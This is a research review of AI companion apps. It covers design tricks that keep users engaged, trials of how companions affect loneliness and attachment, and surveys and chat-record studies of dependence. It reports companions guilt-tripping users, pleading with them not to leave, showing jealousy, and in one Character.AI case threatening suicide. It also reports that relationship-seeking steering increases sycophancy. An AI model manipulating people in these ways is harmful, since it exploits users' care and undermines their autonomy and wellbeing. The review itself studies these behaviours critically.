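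The counts are better evidence that these designs exist than of how much they matter. An app with more screens has more to count, and a tiny "X" counts as much as a companion that begs. The researchers disagreed about 23 of the 276 cases, often because they could not decide when ordinary marketing becomes manipulation. They did not apply the same method to a fitness app or a dating app, so the totals do not show whether companion apps are worse than others. They also did not measure whether any of the designs changed what users did.

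Users' reviews are only a partial check. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 reviews from the Google Play Store and, for each app and type of problem, read the 20 that most closely matched a description of that problem. On average, nearly 14 of the 20 reviews retrieved for technical faults were relevant, compared with about six for each of the two main types of dark pattern. Users may care more about crashes, but they are also unlikely to complain about a trick they have not noticed. Few reviewers use phrases like "choice architecture", which also made relevant reviews harder to find by searching.

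Researchers have also begun to test language models directly. Rauh and colleagues mention DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark that checks the text of leading models for dark patterns. Testing a model outside the app could help show whether clinginess comes from the model or from the companion's instructions. But such a benchmark cannot detect app features such as a locked diary, a daily reward or a hidden cancel button.

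### Companions that ask for care

Audits of new accounts and benchmarks cannot show what happens after months with the same companion. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI system between the ages of 18 and 25. Thirteen also shared parts of their chat histories, so the researchers could read some of what the companions had written.

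Several companions asked users to look after them. One woman said that hers demanded every morning to know whether she really loved him or was only using him. "I kept swearing—but he just wouldn't believe me", she said. A man looking for comfort told his companion that he was tired of studying. It replied that it had begun to wonder whether he would stop talking to it when his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it and ended up comforting it instead.

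That man was using ChatGPT. Four other participants had relationships with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, and another used Grok. General-purpose assistants therefore also produce pleas for reassurance, as apps sold as companions do. An assistant may do this because a user has asked it to play a partner, or because it has picked up the tone of a long romantic conversation.

Some participants found it hard to leave. A Replika user had decided to delete the app after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but her companion's farewell "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in several years later for the study, the companion said it had missed her. Another participant kept returning to an app called Kindroid because the characters' faces and mouths moved convincingly, although no character had pleaded with the participant to stay.

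In the most alarming case, a Character.AI user's companion became controlling and criticised her clothes. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened to kill itself. "That scared me a lot", she said, although she knew it was not a real person. Another user had based the companion on a character with a mental illness from a book she had not read, so the threat may have been faithful role-play. But she had not knowingly chosen that story, and the company could have prevented a character from threatening suicide to stop someone leaving.

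One participant's experience suggests how such scenes could earn the company money. Her companion would quarrel with her and block her, and she had to win him back. The arguments quickly used up her free messages, "and then you have to pay for more". The company profited from the quarrels, but this does not show that it designed the companion to start them. Its records could show whether quarrels became more common as users approached their free-message limit.

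Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns" because they exploit people's impulse to build and maintain relationships. They conclude that companions are "designed to hold onto their users". The interviews and conversations support the narrower claim that companions sometimes behave in ways that hold onto users, but they don't show what the designers intended. The researchers recruited on Reddit, Discord and RedNote and approached people who had posted about their experiences, so dramatic stories are probably over-represented. Participants also chose which messages to share.

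In the experiments with Jessie, guilt did not keep people talking to a chatbot they had known for 15 minutes, but some interviewees felt obliged to comfort a companion they had known for months. This fits De Freitas's suggestion that companions appeal to people's motive to give care. People can feel this pull towards much simpler machines. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* cites a randomised experiment in which a small robot objected fearfully to being switched off. Participants left this robot on more often than one that did not object, and many said they felt sorry for it.

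The researcher Michal Luria told Karpas that almost all users know they are talking to an AI. Luria therefore doubts that regular reminders of this, which many proposed laws would require, will do much to protect people.

### From a design to a harm

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* addresses the separate question of whether any of this hurts people. It proposes chains of cause and effect that researchers could test. In each proposed chain, a cause such as training a model to increase engagement gives the companion a certain trait, which then leads to a harm.

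One trait is "high attachment anxiety", where the companion behaves like an insecure partner. It sends anxious messages, expresses resentment of the user's friends and reacts badly when left alone. In the proposed chain, the user starts seeing other people less to avoid upsetting the companion, which harms their friendships and leaves them less free to live as they choose. Constant demands for reassurance may also exhaust them.

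The evidence supports the early links in this chain better than the later ones. The audit found that companions often object when users leave, and some of Chen and Hiniker's participants described jealousy. One woman began calling her boyfriend "my boy best friend" when talking to her companion because it reacted badly to the word "boyfriend", but she still went to visit him. To establish the later links, researchers would have to run a trial lasting weeks and find that people with a jealous companion spend less time with friends than similar people whose companion encourages them to go out.

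A second trait is a tendency to make users protective. If a companion seems frightened or lonely, a user may keep talking to it out of duty and may feel guilty about deleting it. The paper quotes a Replika user who worried about what would happen to their companion if they could no longer talk to her. The companion had told them that she would be alone. The user had not spoken to her for about a day and felt unable to face her until they had an answer. They worried because they took the companion's apparent needs seriously, and a company could reduce this worry by having the companion say that it does not suffer when the app is closed.

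The paper counts a companion as harmful if it leaves someone worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is demanding, because even a very helpful companion can fail it. Suppose a companion makes a widower much less lonely but pleads with him to stay each night, so that he loses half an hour's sleep. He may be far better off than he was without it, but the pleading still harms him by this definition, because a companion that let him go to bed would have been better. This is a sensible way to judge a single feature, but it would be misleading as a verdict on the whole product, since almost anything could be designed better.

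When a user leaves to meet friends, a better-designed companion could say, "Enjoy your time with friends! I'll be here when you get back." It is harder to design a good end to the relationship. The paper gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet from the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which upset many children. But some Tamagotchis that were well cared for grew up, found a partner and moved away. A companion could likewise reach a happy ending once the user no longer needed it.

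## Randomised trials of companion use

People who download an AI companion may be lonelier than others to begin with, so their loneliness does not show that the companion caused it. Randomised trials avoid this problem by randomly assigning who uses a companion, or which version they use. The trials so far have lasted about five weeks at most. They show brief relief from loneliness and some growth in attachment, but no lasting improvement in wellbeing and no clear harm to it.

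### Fifteen minutes of comfort

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, reports several experiments with Jessie, the companion chatbot they later used in the farewell experiments. In one, 296 people spent 15 minutes talking to Jessie, talking to another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell by 6.8 points among people who knew they were talking to a chatbot and by 7.1 among those who talked to a person, but rose by 4.9 among those who did nothing. The researchers excluded about half of the original 601 participants, mostly over a confusing question about the survey, but the results held when they put those people back. The more serious weakness is that the analysis included only 54 people who talked to the chatbot and 46 who talked to a person, too few to show that the two reduced loneliness equally.

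A chatbot's warmth seems to affect how much it reduces loneliness. In a later experiment with 1,381 people, loneliness fell by 8.7 points after 15 minutes with the companion, but by only 2.1 points after the same time with an assistant that used the same language model. A chatbot that could only do sums, convert units and correct grammar had no measurable effect. The researchers had told the assistant to be formal and avoid emotional replies, which made it colder than ChatGPT usually is, so the gap between real companions and real assistants is probably smaller.

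Asking people about loneliness before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement afterwards, so the researchers ran another experiment with 713 people and asked only at the end. Average loneliness scores were 25.6 for people who had talked to the companion and 36.9 for those who had used the chatbot limited to grammar and sums. Prompting therefore doesn't explain the whole effect, although 15 minutes with the limited chatbot may have been dispiriting.

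The researchers also asked people to talk to Jessie for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only reported how lonely they felt each day. The analysis covered 314 chatbot users and 362 controls. Loneliness fell by an average of 5.9 points during a session. Afterwards the chatbot users were less lonely than the controls, though the difference was statistically clear on only four of the seven days.

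The relief seems to have worn off by the next day. Over the week, chatbot users' loneliness scores averaged 36.6 before their sessions. The controls, who had no chatbot, scored 37.1 on the second day, 35.0 on the third and 33.1 on the fifth. Their loneliness fell at least as fast as the chatbot users' did, perhaps because they took the daily questions as a sign that someone cared. The trial is good evidence that a chat can comfort people for a while, but it does not show that a week of chats leaves them less lonely. Dropout was also higher in the chatbot group (23%) than in the control group (14%), and people who disliked Jessie had the most reason to leave.

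### A fellow student or a word game

In *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily activities for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen first-year student, talking to a supportive chatbot called Sam, or writing one sentence in a journal. Loneliness fell only among those who texted a student, by about 9% according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*.

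Sam did help in the short term. UBC's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), reports that students were in a less negative mood after talking to Sam than after writing in the journal. This result is more consistent with the one-week trial of Jessie than the headlines suggest. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a chat, while Li and colleagues measured it on day 15 with a general questionnaire.

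Sam also expressed more empathy than the human partners did. The lead researcher, Ruo-Ning Li, suggests that students benefited from being able to support someone in return. The trial did not test this, and there are simpler explanations. De Freitas points out that students in the human group had met briefly face to face beforehand, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student might also turn up at a lecture or introduce their partner to other people. The result may not apply to people who have few chances to meet others. Elizabeth Dunn, the study's senior author, says companions might be more valuable to elderly people, for example.

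In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The groups did not differ measurably in loneliness, in social health or in how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.45 standard deviations (a measure of how much people vary) or more, which would be a large effect for ten minutes a day.

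One difference was that Replika users reported a stronger wish for company after a week, averaging 1.95 on a five-point scale compared with 1.46 for the word-game players. The gap was similar after two weeks and had gone by the third. Guingrich and Graziano describe this as a desire to connect with other people, but they asked only whether participants wanted company, support or someone to talk to, which either a person or Replika could provide.

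People who attributed more human qualities to Replika also tended to say that it had improved their social life. This was only a correlation, and it did not appear in their social health scores. People who enjoy Replika may be more inclined both to see it as humanlike and to say that it has helped them.

### What OpenAI and MIT randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, compared different ways of using ChatGPT. The researchers analysed data from 981 people they had asked to use it for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to conversations about personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever the participant liked. The engaging voice sounded more expressive and gave more emotionally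 responsive answers, so any effect it had could come from its tone or its words.

The differences between these groups were very small. After the researchers allowed for time spent, voice users finished the month 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users on a 1-to-4 scale. They also scored 0.07 to 0.11 points lower on emotional dependence, on a 1-to-5 scale. People who discussed personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but 0.06 points less dependent. The average dependence score after the first week was only 1.45, so most participants showed little sign of dependence for any design to reduce.

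Adjusting for time spent also makes the comparison between voice and text less reliable. People used ChatGPT for 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 minutes by text. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day was therefore more unusual than someone who spoke for ten minutes, and may have been more drawn to ChatGPT from the start. Comparing people who spent equal time could make text look more conducive to dependence than it is.

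More alarmingly, the study found that people who used ChatGPT for longer finished the month lonelier and more dependent, and spent less time with other people. This result was not randomised, because participants chose how much to talk beyond a set minimum, and their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to ChatGPT more because they were lonely. Fang and colleagues accounted for people's loneliness at the start, but that cannot rule out the influence of later events.

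Participants as a whole became slightly less lonely over the month and socialised slightly less. Because every group used ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot or something else, such as the holidays, caused either change.

### Turning relationship-seeking up and down

To test whether a friendlier chatbot creates more attachment, researchers need to change its friendliness and as little else as possible. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* by altering the internal workings of one of Meta's Llama models.

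A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk and colleagues prepared thousands of pairs of replies to the same message. One reply sought a relationship, for example by joking, claiming to have feelings or showing an interest in the user's life, while the other was impersonal. The researchers then trained a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers that makes the first kind of reply more likely when added to the activations and the second more likely when subtracted. If a stands for the original activations and v for the vector, the altered activations are

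a + λv

The multiplier λ sets how relationship-seeking the model is. The researchers used five settings, from −1 (the coldest and most formal) through 0 (the ordinary model) to +1 (the most relationship-seeking). The steered model largely resisted users' requests to behave differently. Telling the model to be friendly would have been easier, but such requests could have undone that instruction.

The vector affected sycophancy as well as friendliness. On a standard test, the model's rate of sycophancy rose from 37% at a setting of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5, both slightly outside the range used in the trial. Some of the effects that the researchers attribute to relationship-seeking could therefore come from flattery.

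The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, about 90% of whom finished. Each participant talked to one version of the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also randomly assigned participants to discuss emotional topics or debate British politics, and to use a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Memory made little difference to most outcomes.

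People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less as time went on. In the first session, they rated them 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding versions on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Attachment grew, however. Across the month, users of the relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder when the week's conversations ended, and this gap widened. They also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future.

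Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation of "wanting" from "liking", which also occurs in addiction. They classified the 23% of participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependency, but about 25% would have shown this pattern if each person's wanting and liking had risen or fallen at random. The randomised comparison is more informative. One extra person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking rather than a relationship-avoiding version, and one for every 11 when the researchers combined relationship-seeking with emotional conversation.

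Even this pattern falls well short of emotional dependence. The researchers measured wanting by asking participants once a week whether they felt sad that the conversations had finished. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people are often sad when something they enjoy ends, even if they don't depend on it. The schedule gave participants no chance to use the chatbot too much or to try to cut down.

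The researchers included one test of behaviour, letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye at the end of the study. Forty-four per cent did so, but the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups did not clearly differ. Many participants also said goodbye to the coldest version, and 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with no more than 3.5% for any other version.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at a moderate dose of around +0.5, and the most effusive version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 scored about 0.28 on the same scale, so making a typical model somewhat friendlier could increase attachment. A company that chooses between models based on a single conversation would also overestimate how much people will enjoy the friendlier one a month later.

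After four weeks, the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding groups had the same average emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. This margin is narrow enough to make a large average benefit or harm from friendliness over that period unlikely. People felt better immediately after talking to a friendlier version of the AI, but this effect faded with repetition.

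Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. Compared with 1,506 people in a separate study who had talked to the chatbot only once, those who debated politics had improved and those who discussed emotional topics had stayed about the same. This suggests that emotional conversation did no harm but lacked the benefit of debating politics. However, the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the two studies.

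### Choosing an AI listener

Trial participants usually can't choose whether they talk to an AI or a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. The analysis covered 944 people in two experiments, one with GPT-4o and the other with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each conversation lasted five minutes.

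About two-thirds of participants had chosen the AI. Among these, those who got the AI enjoyed the conversation more than those who got a person, by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale. People who had chosen a human did not find the AI significantly more empathetic or enjoyable than a human partner, but they were somewhat more satisfied with it, so the paper's title slightly overstates the result. A language model rated the AI in the transcripts as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, which suggests that the difference lay in how people received its replies.

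The researchers randomised the partner but not the preference, so the experiments do not show that choosing an AI makes its support better. People who chose the AI may simply like talking to one. To test the effect of choice, researchers would have to let some people choose and give others no say.

Before the conversation, 68% of those who went on to talk to an AI said they would prefer one, as did 62% of those who went on to talk to a person. Afterwards, 70.1% of the AI group and 45.5% of the human group said they would choose an AI next time. Preference for AI therefore rose by about 2 percentage points after a conversation with an AI and fell by about 17 after one with a person. These changes are approximate, because the first question offered "another participant" and the second "a human stranger". Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to an AI makes people more willing to choose one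 again, but most of the final difference between the groups seems to have come from meeting a stranger, who turned out to be less judgemental than people had feared.

A new analysis of the OpenAI and MIT trial provides better evidence that AI conversations change preferences. At the start and end of the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could name both humans and AI.

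| Type of conversation | Would choose AI: start | End | Would choose a human: start | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Participant's own choice | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Impersonal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

All participants used ChatGPT, but preference for AI grew only among those who could talk about themselves. Because the researchers had assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused the change. This result is compatible with the slightly lower emotional dependence that Fang and colleagues found after personal conversations, since a person can prefer to discuss a problem with ChatGPT and still manage well without it. Participants' answers don't show whom they actually turned to.

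Shi and colleagues add that 2,539 people had enrolled in this trial. Many dropped out, and the researchers excluded others for missing tasks or using the chatbot too little. The 981 who remained were probably more comfortable with ChatGPT than those who left.

### Why the results differ

Differences in what the trials compared explain much of their disagreement. The table also gives the approximate total time each participant spent talking to a chatbot.

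| Trial | Minutes per person | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 105 | Daily questions only | Less lonely just after a chat |
| Li and colleagues | Daily chats for two weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Less lonely only after texting a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 210 | Word games | No measurable effect on loneliness |
| Fang and colleagues | 150 | Other ways of using ChatGPT | Very small differences |
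| Kirk and colleagues | 100–200 | Colder versions of the same model | More attachment, same wellbeing |
| Shi and colleagues, two experiments | 5 | A human stranger | AI rated better mainly by those who chose it |

Talking to a companion can easily be better than sitting in silence but worse than talking to a potential friend, so people deciding whether to use one need to know what they would otherwise do with the time. A student who would otherwise have gone to a party is in a different position from a night-shift worker who gets home at 4 a.m.

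The doses were also small. Even Guingrich and Graziano's participants talked to Replika for only about three and a half hours in total. Character.AI's chief executive has said that its active users average two hours a day, and at that rate a user would pass three and a half hours on the second day.

The trials' findings are most consistent on attachment. In a five-week trial by Chandra and colleagues, which Guingrich and Graziano summarise, 89 people had social and emotional conversations with chatbots, while 60 others used AI as usual. The first group became more attached to the chatbots but not more dependent on them. They also came to enjoy other people's company more.

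Most participants in these trials were new to AI companionship. In the OpenAI and MIT trial, about 71% had never used a companion app. Existing users differ because they already know they like it. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 companion users talk to a plain chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, their opinions of it had moved closer to their opinions of their own companions. The study had no randomised comparison, but it suggests that experienced users may bond with a new chatbot in ways that newcomers do not.

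Stopping use may also have different effects from starting it. When Zhao and colleagues asked regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, loneliness fell and social interaction increased. But most were not giving up a companion, and they may have asked coworkers for help instead.

Longer studies have so far relied on surveys. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes a survey in which Dunn and Dunnigan Folk questioned about 2,000 adults four times over a year and found that increased chatbot use was associated with greater loneliness later. A year is long enough for friendships to fade, but the researchers did not assign anyone to use chatbots, so something else, such as illness or unemployment, could have caused both changes.

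### Beyond a month of assigned use

No trial has followed companion users for years, or compared users whose app sends messages every night urging them to stay with users whose app does not. The farewell experiments tested such messages for up to ten minutes, on people who had just started using the chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano's participants used Replika itself, with whatever retention features it had at the time, but the researchers did not vary those features. Participants in the trials were also adults, most of them in reasonable health, who were paid to keep up a routine. The trials therefore cannot show who would have grown bored and left, or who would have talked late into the night.

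Averages can hide rare but serious harm. Suppose a friendlier chatbot made one user in 200 worse off by two standard deviations, a severe decline, and had no effect on anyone else. On a service with 12 million users, 60,000 people would be harmed, but average emotional health would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations, well within the margin of error in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

Researchers could recruit people who already use a companion and pay a random half to cut down, as Allcott and colleagues did with social media. This would avoid assigning lonely people to years with a companion that might harm them, which would be unethical. Users who wanted the money, tried to cut down and could not would be much stronger evidence of dependence than users who felt sad on a given day. Companies already run randomised experiments to find out what keeps people talking. A company could use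 the same method to remove pleading messages from the app for a random half of consenting users, then compare the two groups' sleep, friendships and cancellations over a year.

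## Measuring dependence in surveys and chat records

Most trial participants were new to AI companions, so the trials cannot show how many established users depend on one. To find out, researchers survey existing users or read their chat records. Both methods have found a great deal of affection, but neither has yet produced a reliable count of users who want to cut down and cannot.

### Building a scale of attachment

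Psychologists cannot observe an emotional bond directly, so they write a set of statements, ask people how strongly they agree with each one, and combine the answers into a score. In *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) built one such scale, the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI). They interviewed 52 adults who had emotional relationships with chatbots and wrote 51 statements based on the interviews. Three experts then rated all 51 for relevance and clarity, and the researchers dropped two.

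The researchers put the remaining statements to 673 Chinese chatbot users. They randomly split the 474 who saw the AI as a confidant, friend, partner or relative in half. On the first half's answers, they used factor analysis, which groups statements whose answers tend to rise and fall together. This left 20 statements in four groups of five. The same grouping fitted the second half's answers acceptably, so it was probably not an accident of one sample.

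| Group | What a typical statement says |
|---|---|
| Emotional realism | The AI genuinely cares about me |
| Separation anxiety | I would be heartbroken if an update made the AI forget me |
| Emotional investment | I often tell the AI about my daily life |
| Romantic intimacy | I enjoy intimate interactions with the AI |

People who called the AI a friend, partner or relative averaged 4.17 out of 5 on HAABI, while those who called it a tool or assistant averaged 2.23. HAABI can therefore distinguish close relationships from distant ones. Chen and colleagues present it as a neutral measure of bonding. It would be a poor test for dependence because none of its 20 statements concerns failed attempts to cut down, lost sleep or neglected friends.

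Using the total score as such a test would count affection as a symptom. A contented user who agrees completely with the 15 statements about realism, investment and intimacy, and disagrees completely with the five about separation, would average 4.0. A user who gives the top score to every statement about separation and a 2 to everything else would average only 2.75, despite being more likely to be dependent. In the survey, people with higher scores also tended to say that the AI made their lives more meaningful and hopeful, so a cut-off based on the total would flag many people who feel better for using it.

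Chen and colleagues also removed every statement worded in the opposite direction, such as one describing the AI as ultimately just a program. Answers to these statements had clustered together because of their wording, which is a common problem. But without them, someone who tends to agree with any statement in a questionnaire will appear deeply bonded.

### Borrowing from addiction research

Other researchers treat dependence as a behavioural addiction, a compulsion like problem gambling that involves no drug. In a survey of 303 Replika and Character.AI users, Hwang and colleagues adapted statements from a Facebook addiction questionnaire. These covered salience (the companion dominates the user's thoughts), tolerance (the user wants more and more of it) and withdrawal (the user feels bad without it).

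These statements are closer to dependence than warmth is, but an enthusiast could easily agree with some of them. One is that the user spends "a lot of time thinking about or chatting with" the companion, which is also true of many people with a new hobby. To respond to the withdrawal statement, users have to imagine being unable to use the companion, and they may guess wrongly how they would feel. Hwang and colleagues left out the parts of the Facebook questionnaire on failed attempts to cut down and damage to work or studies, even though those parts come closest to the definition of dependence.

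Some of these users also had the weekly conversations described earlier with a plain chatbot. They answered the same questions about it, which accidentally tested the statements. After a single conversation, their average scores for salience and tolerance were within 0.2 points of the scores for their own companions, on a seven-point scale. Hardly anyone becomes preoccupied with a chatbot that quickly, so the scores must partly reflect how people feel about chatbots in general, or how they tend to answer questionnaires. Withdrawal scores were more believable because they stayed at least 0.6 points lower for the plain chatbot in all four weeks, as one would expect if people would miss their own companion more.

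Hwang and colleagues also proposed that companionship develops in steps. In their account, people who see a companion as able to think and act feel that they have a relationship with it, then talk to it more deeply, and then become attached or dependent. Almost every version of this chain that they tested fitted the survey data. But participants answered all the questions at once, so the researchers had to take the order of the steps from theory. When they swapped the two middle steps, about half of the chains still fitted.

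### Who chooses a companion?

Estimates of how common companionship is depend on how it is measured. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. Only 11.8% chose companionship as their main reason for using it, but 51.0% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when describing their relationship with their favourite character. Among the 237 people who donated some of their chats, 92.9% had at least one conversation that a language model classified as companionship. Some of those conversations were romantic role-play, which the users may have seen only as fiction.

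Surveys of the general public vary just as widely. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites US surveys in which 4% of adults used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. In another national survey, about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. These surveys covered different age groups and asked about different things. None of the figures is an estimate of dependence, which is very different from having tried an app once.

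Zhang and colleagues also asked about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging, and averaged the answers into a wellbeing score. People who mainly wanted companionship scored about half a point lower than others who used Character.AI just as intensively. The headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) suggests that companions may be responsible. The researchers acknowledge that the survey cannot establish this, because unhappy people may be more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot.

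A hypothetical example shows how comparing users with non-users can mislead. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 adults are lonely, that 30% of the lonely adults and 5% of the others start using an AI companion, and that it has no effect on anyone's loneliness. The users would be 60 lonely people and 40 others, so a survey would find that 60% of users are lonely, compared with 16% of non-users. Even if the companion ended the loneliness of 15 of the 60 lonely users, 45% of users would still be lonely, and the companion would still look harmful.

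Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing users of the same app, but those users still chose what to use it for. People with fewer friends and relatives to confide in were more likely to want companionship. The gap in wellbeing fell from 0.48 to 0.22 points in a model that accounted for the number of confidants, but that model also left out how intensively people used the app. Depression or a recent bereavement could explain some of the remaining gap.

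If companions caused the unhappiness, one might expect the gap in wellbeing to widen with heavier use. It widened when the researchers identified companion users by their main reason for using Character.AI, but not clearly when they used people's descriptions of the relationship or their chats. Across the whole survey, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher wellbeing.

### Following users for a year

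Surveying the same people more than once can help establish whether heavy use or low wellbeing came first. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users for *Living with AI Companions*, then surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. They found that heavier use in the first survey did not directly predict lower wellbeing in the second, after accounting for initial wellbeing.

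The researchers nevertheless conclude that sustained use is linked to lower wellbeing because it displaces time with other people. People who used Character.AI heavily at the start tended to use it heavily a year later, and heavy users at that point saw less of other people and felt worse. But the second survey measured later use, wellbeing and time with others at the same time. Someone whose marriage ended in the tenth month might see fewer people, feel miserable and talk to characters more, which would produce the same pattern. The indirect link was also very small. A difference of one standard deviation in initial use went with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations in later wellbeing.

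Nearly 63% of the original participants did not return, mostly because they had left the recruitment site. Participants who had used Character.AI more intensively and those with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The researchers adjusted for these differences, but they could not determine from the adjustment what happened to the people who were missing. Because heavier users were less likely to return, the follow-up survey is also likely to have missed cases of dependence.

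The results on quitting are more reassuring. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 had stopped using Character.AI. Intensive users were more likely to have continued, but people who mainly used it for companionship were about as likely to have stopped as anyone else. A small dependent group could still be hidden in that average.

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn used a year-long survey to test whether chatbot use predicted later loneliness and whether loneliness predicted later chatbot use. Increased chatbot use predicted greater loneliness when they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation. With a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Lonely people seem to turn to chatbots, but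 the evidence that chatbots then make them lonelier depends on how loneliness is measured, and Folk and Dunn describe their analysis as exploratory.

### What companies find in conversations

Chat records show what people wrote, without relying on their memory or self-knowledge. Companies hold millions of these records and can use language models to read them in bulk. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's researchers used classifiers, programs that label conversations, to look for emotional cues. Most of the users they sampled had fairly neutral or practical conversations, but a small group of heavy users had conversations that frequently contained emotional cues.

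In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed signs of possibly heightened emotional attachment. A few months earlier, Anthropic had reported that 2.9% of conversations with Claude involved emotional support, advice or companionship, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

The two companies' figures are not comparable, because OpenAI counted users and Anthropic counted conversations. Suppose 100 people each have ten conversations a week. If one person talks to the chatbot only for companionship, 1% of conversations are for companionship, the same as if ten people each had one such conversation. The first case might involve dependence, while the second probably doesn't.

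Early in 2026, Anthropic's researchers looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. They found severe potential for this in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but it was more common when people discussed relationships. Users tended to rate conversations with potential for distortion more highly than others. Dependence is a separate problem, but these ratings are further evidence that a company cannot rely on users' approval to detect when a chatbot is doing harm.

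### Looking for overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues closely examined a much smaller set of records, 114 chat histories donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. The set excludes histories that consisted only of role-play. They drew on earlier research to list 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance, which they define as reliance that has become compulsive, exclusive or damaging to a person's autonomy. Three to five people labelled each history, and a label counted only if a majority agreed on it.

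At least one of the behaviours appeared in 72 histories, or 63.2%. The table shows eight of the 14.

| Behaviour | Histories | Share of all 114 |
|---|---|---|
| Treating the AI as a genuine companion | 58 | 51% |
| Sharing private life | 35 | 31% |
| Trusting the AI's personal advice | 22 | 19% |
| Seeking comfort from the AI | 16 | 14% |
| Letting the AI judge emotional matters | 13 | 11% |
| Saying that only the AI can meet one's needs | 5 | 4% |
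| Saying that one need not talk to others | 5 | 4% |
| Returning compulsively | 1 | 1% |

The 63.2% figure would greatly overestimate dependence, for the same reason a high HAABI score would. One user was classed as treating the AI as a genuine companion after asking a character about its "life as a spy". Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour proves a problem. The behaviours closest to dependence appeared in only a handful of chat histories.

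That does not mean dependence is rare, because a transcript seldom shows that someone has tried to quit or is losing sleep. Many of the histories were also short. Of the 63 people whose records had usable dates, half had histories that spanned about two and a half hours or less. Five of the 114 histories contained 61% of the messages that showed signs of overreliance.

The researchers separately looked for harm connected with the AI, which they found in 12 histories, or 10.5%. The cases ranged widely in seriousness. When one man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, it asked his name, which left him feeling unheard and heartbroken. Another user had an awkward first chat with a character called Sarah and turned down its offer of friendship. A third was sad that there seemed to be nobody but an AI to confide in. The conversation may have made that person more aware of an existing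 loneliness, but the chat record can't show whether the AI had helped cause that loneliness.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether three openly available language models could find the behaviours automatically. For 12 of the 14, at least one version of the test gave satisfactory results. None of the models detected the other two, which were returning compulsively and saying that one doesn't need to talk to others. There were only six examples of these two behaviours combined, too few to show much about how well a model could learn to find them. But a company that used these detectors today would detect affection better than compulsion.

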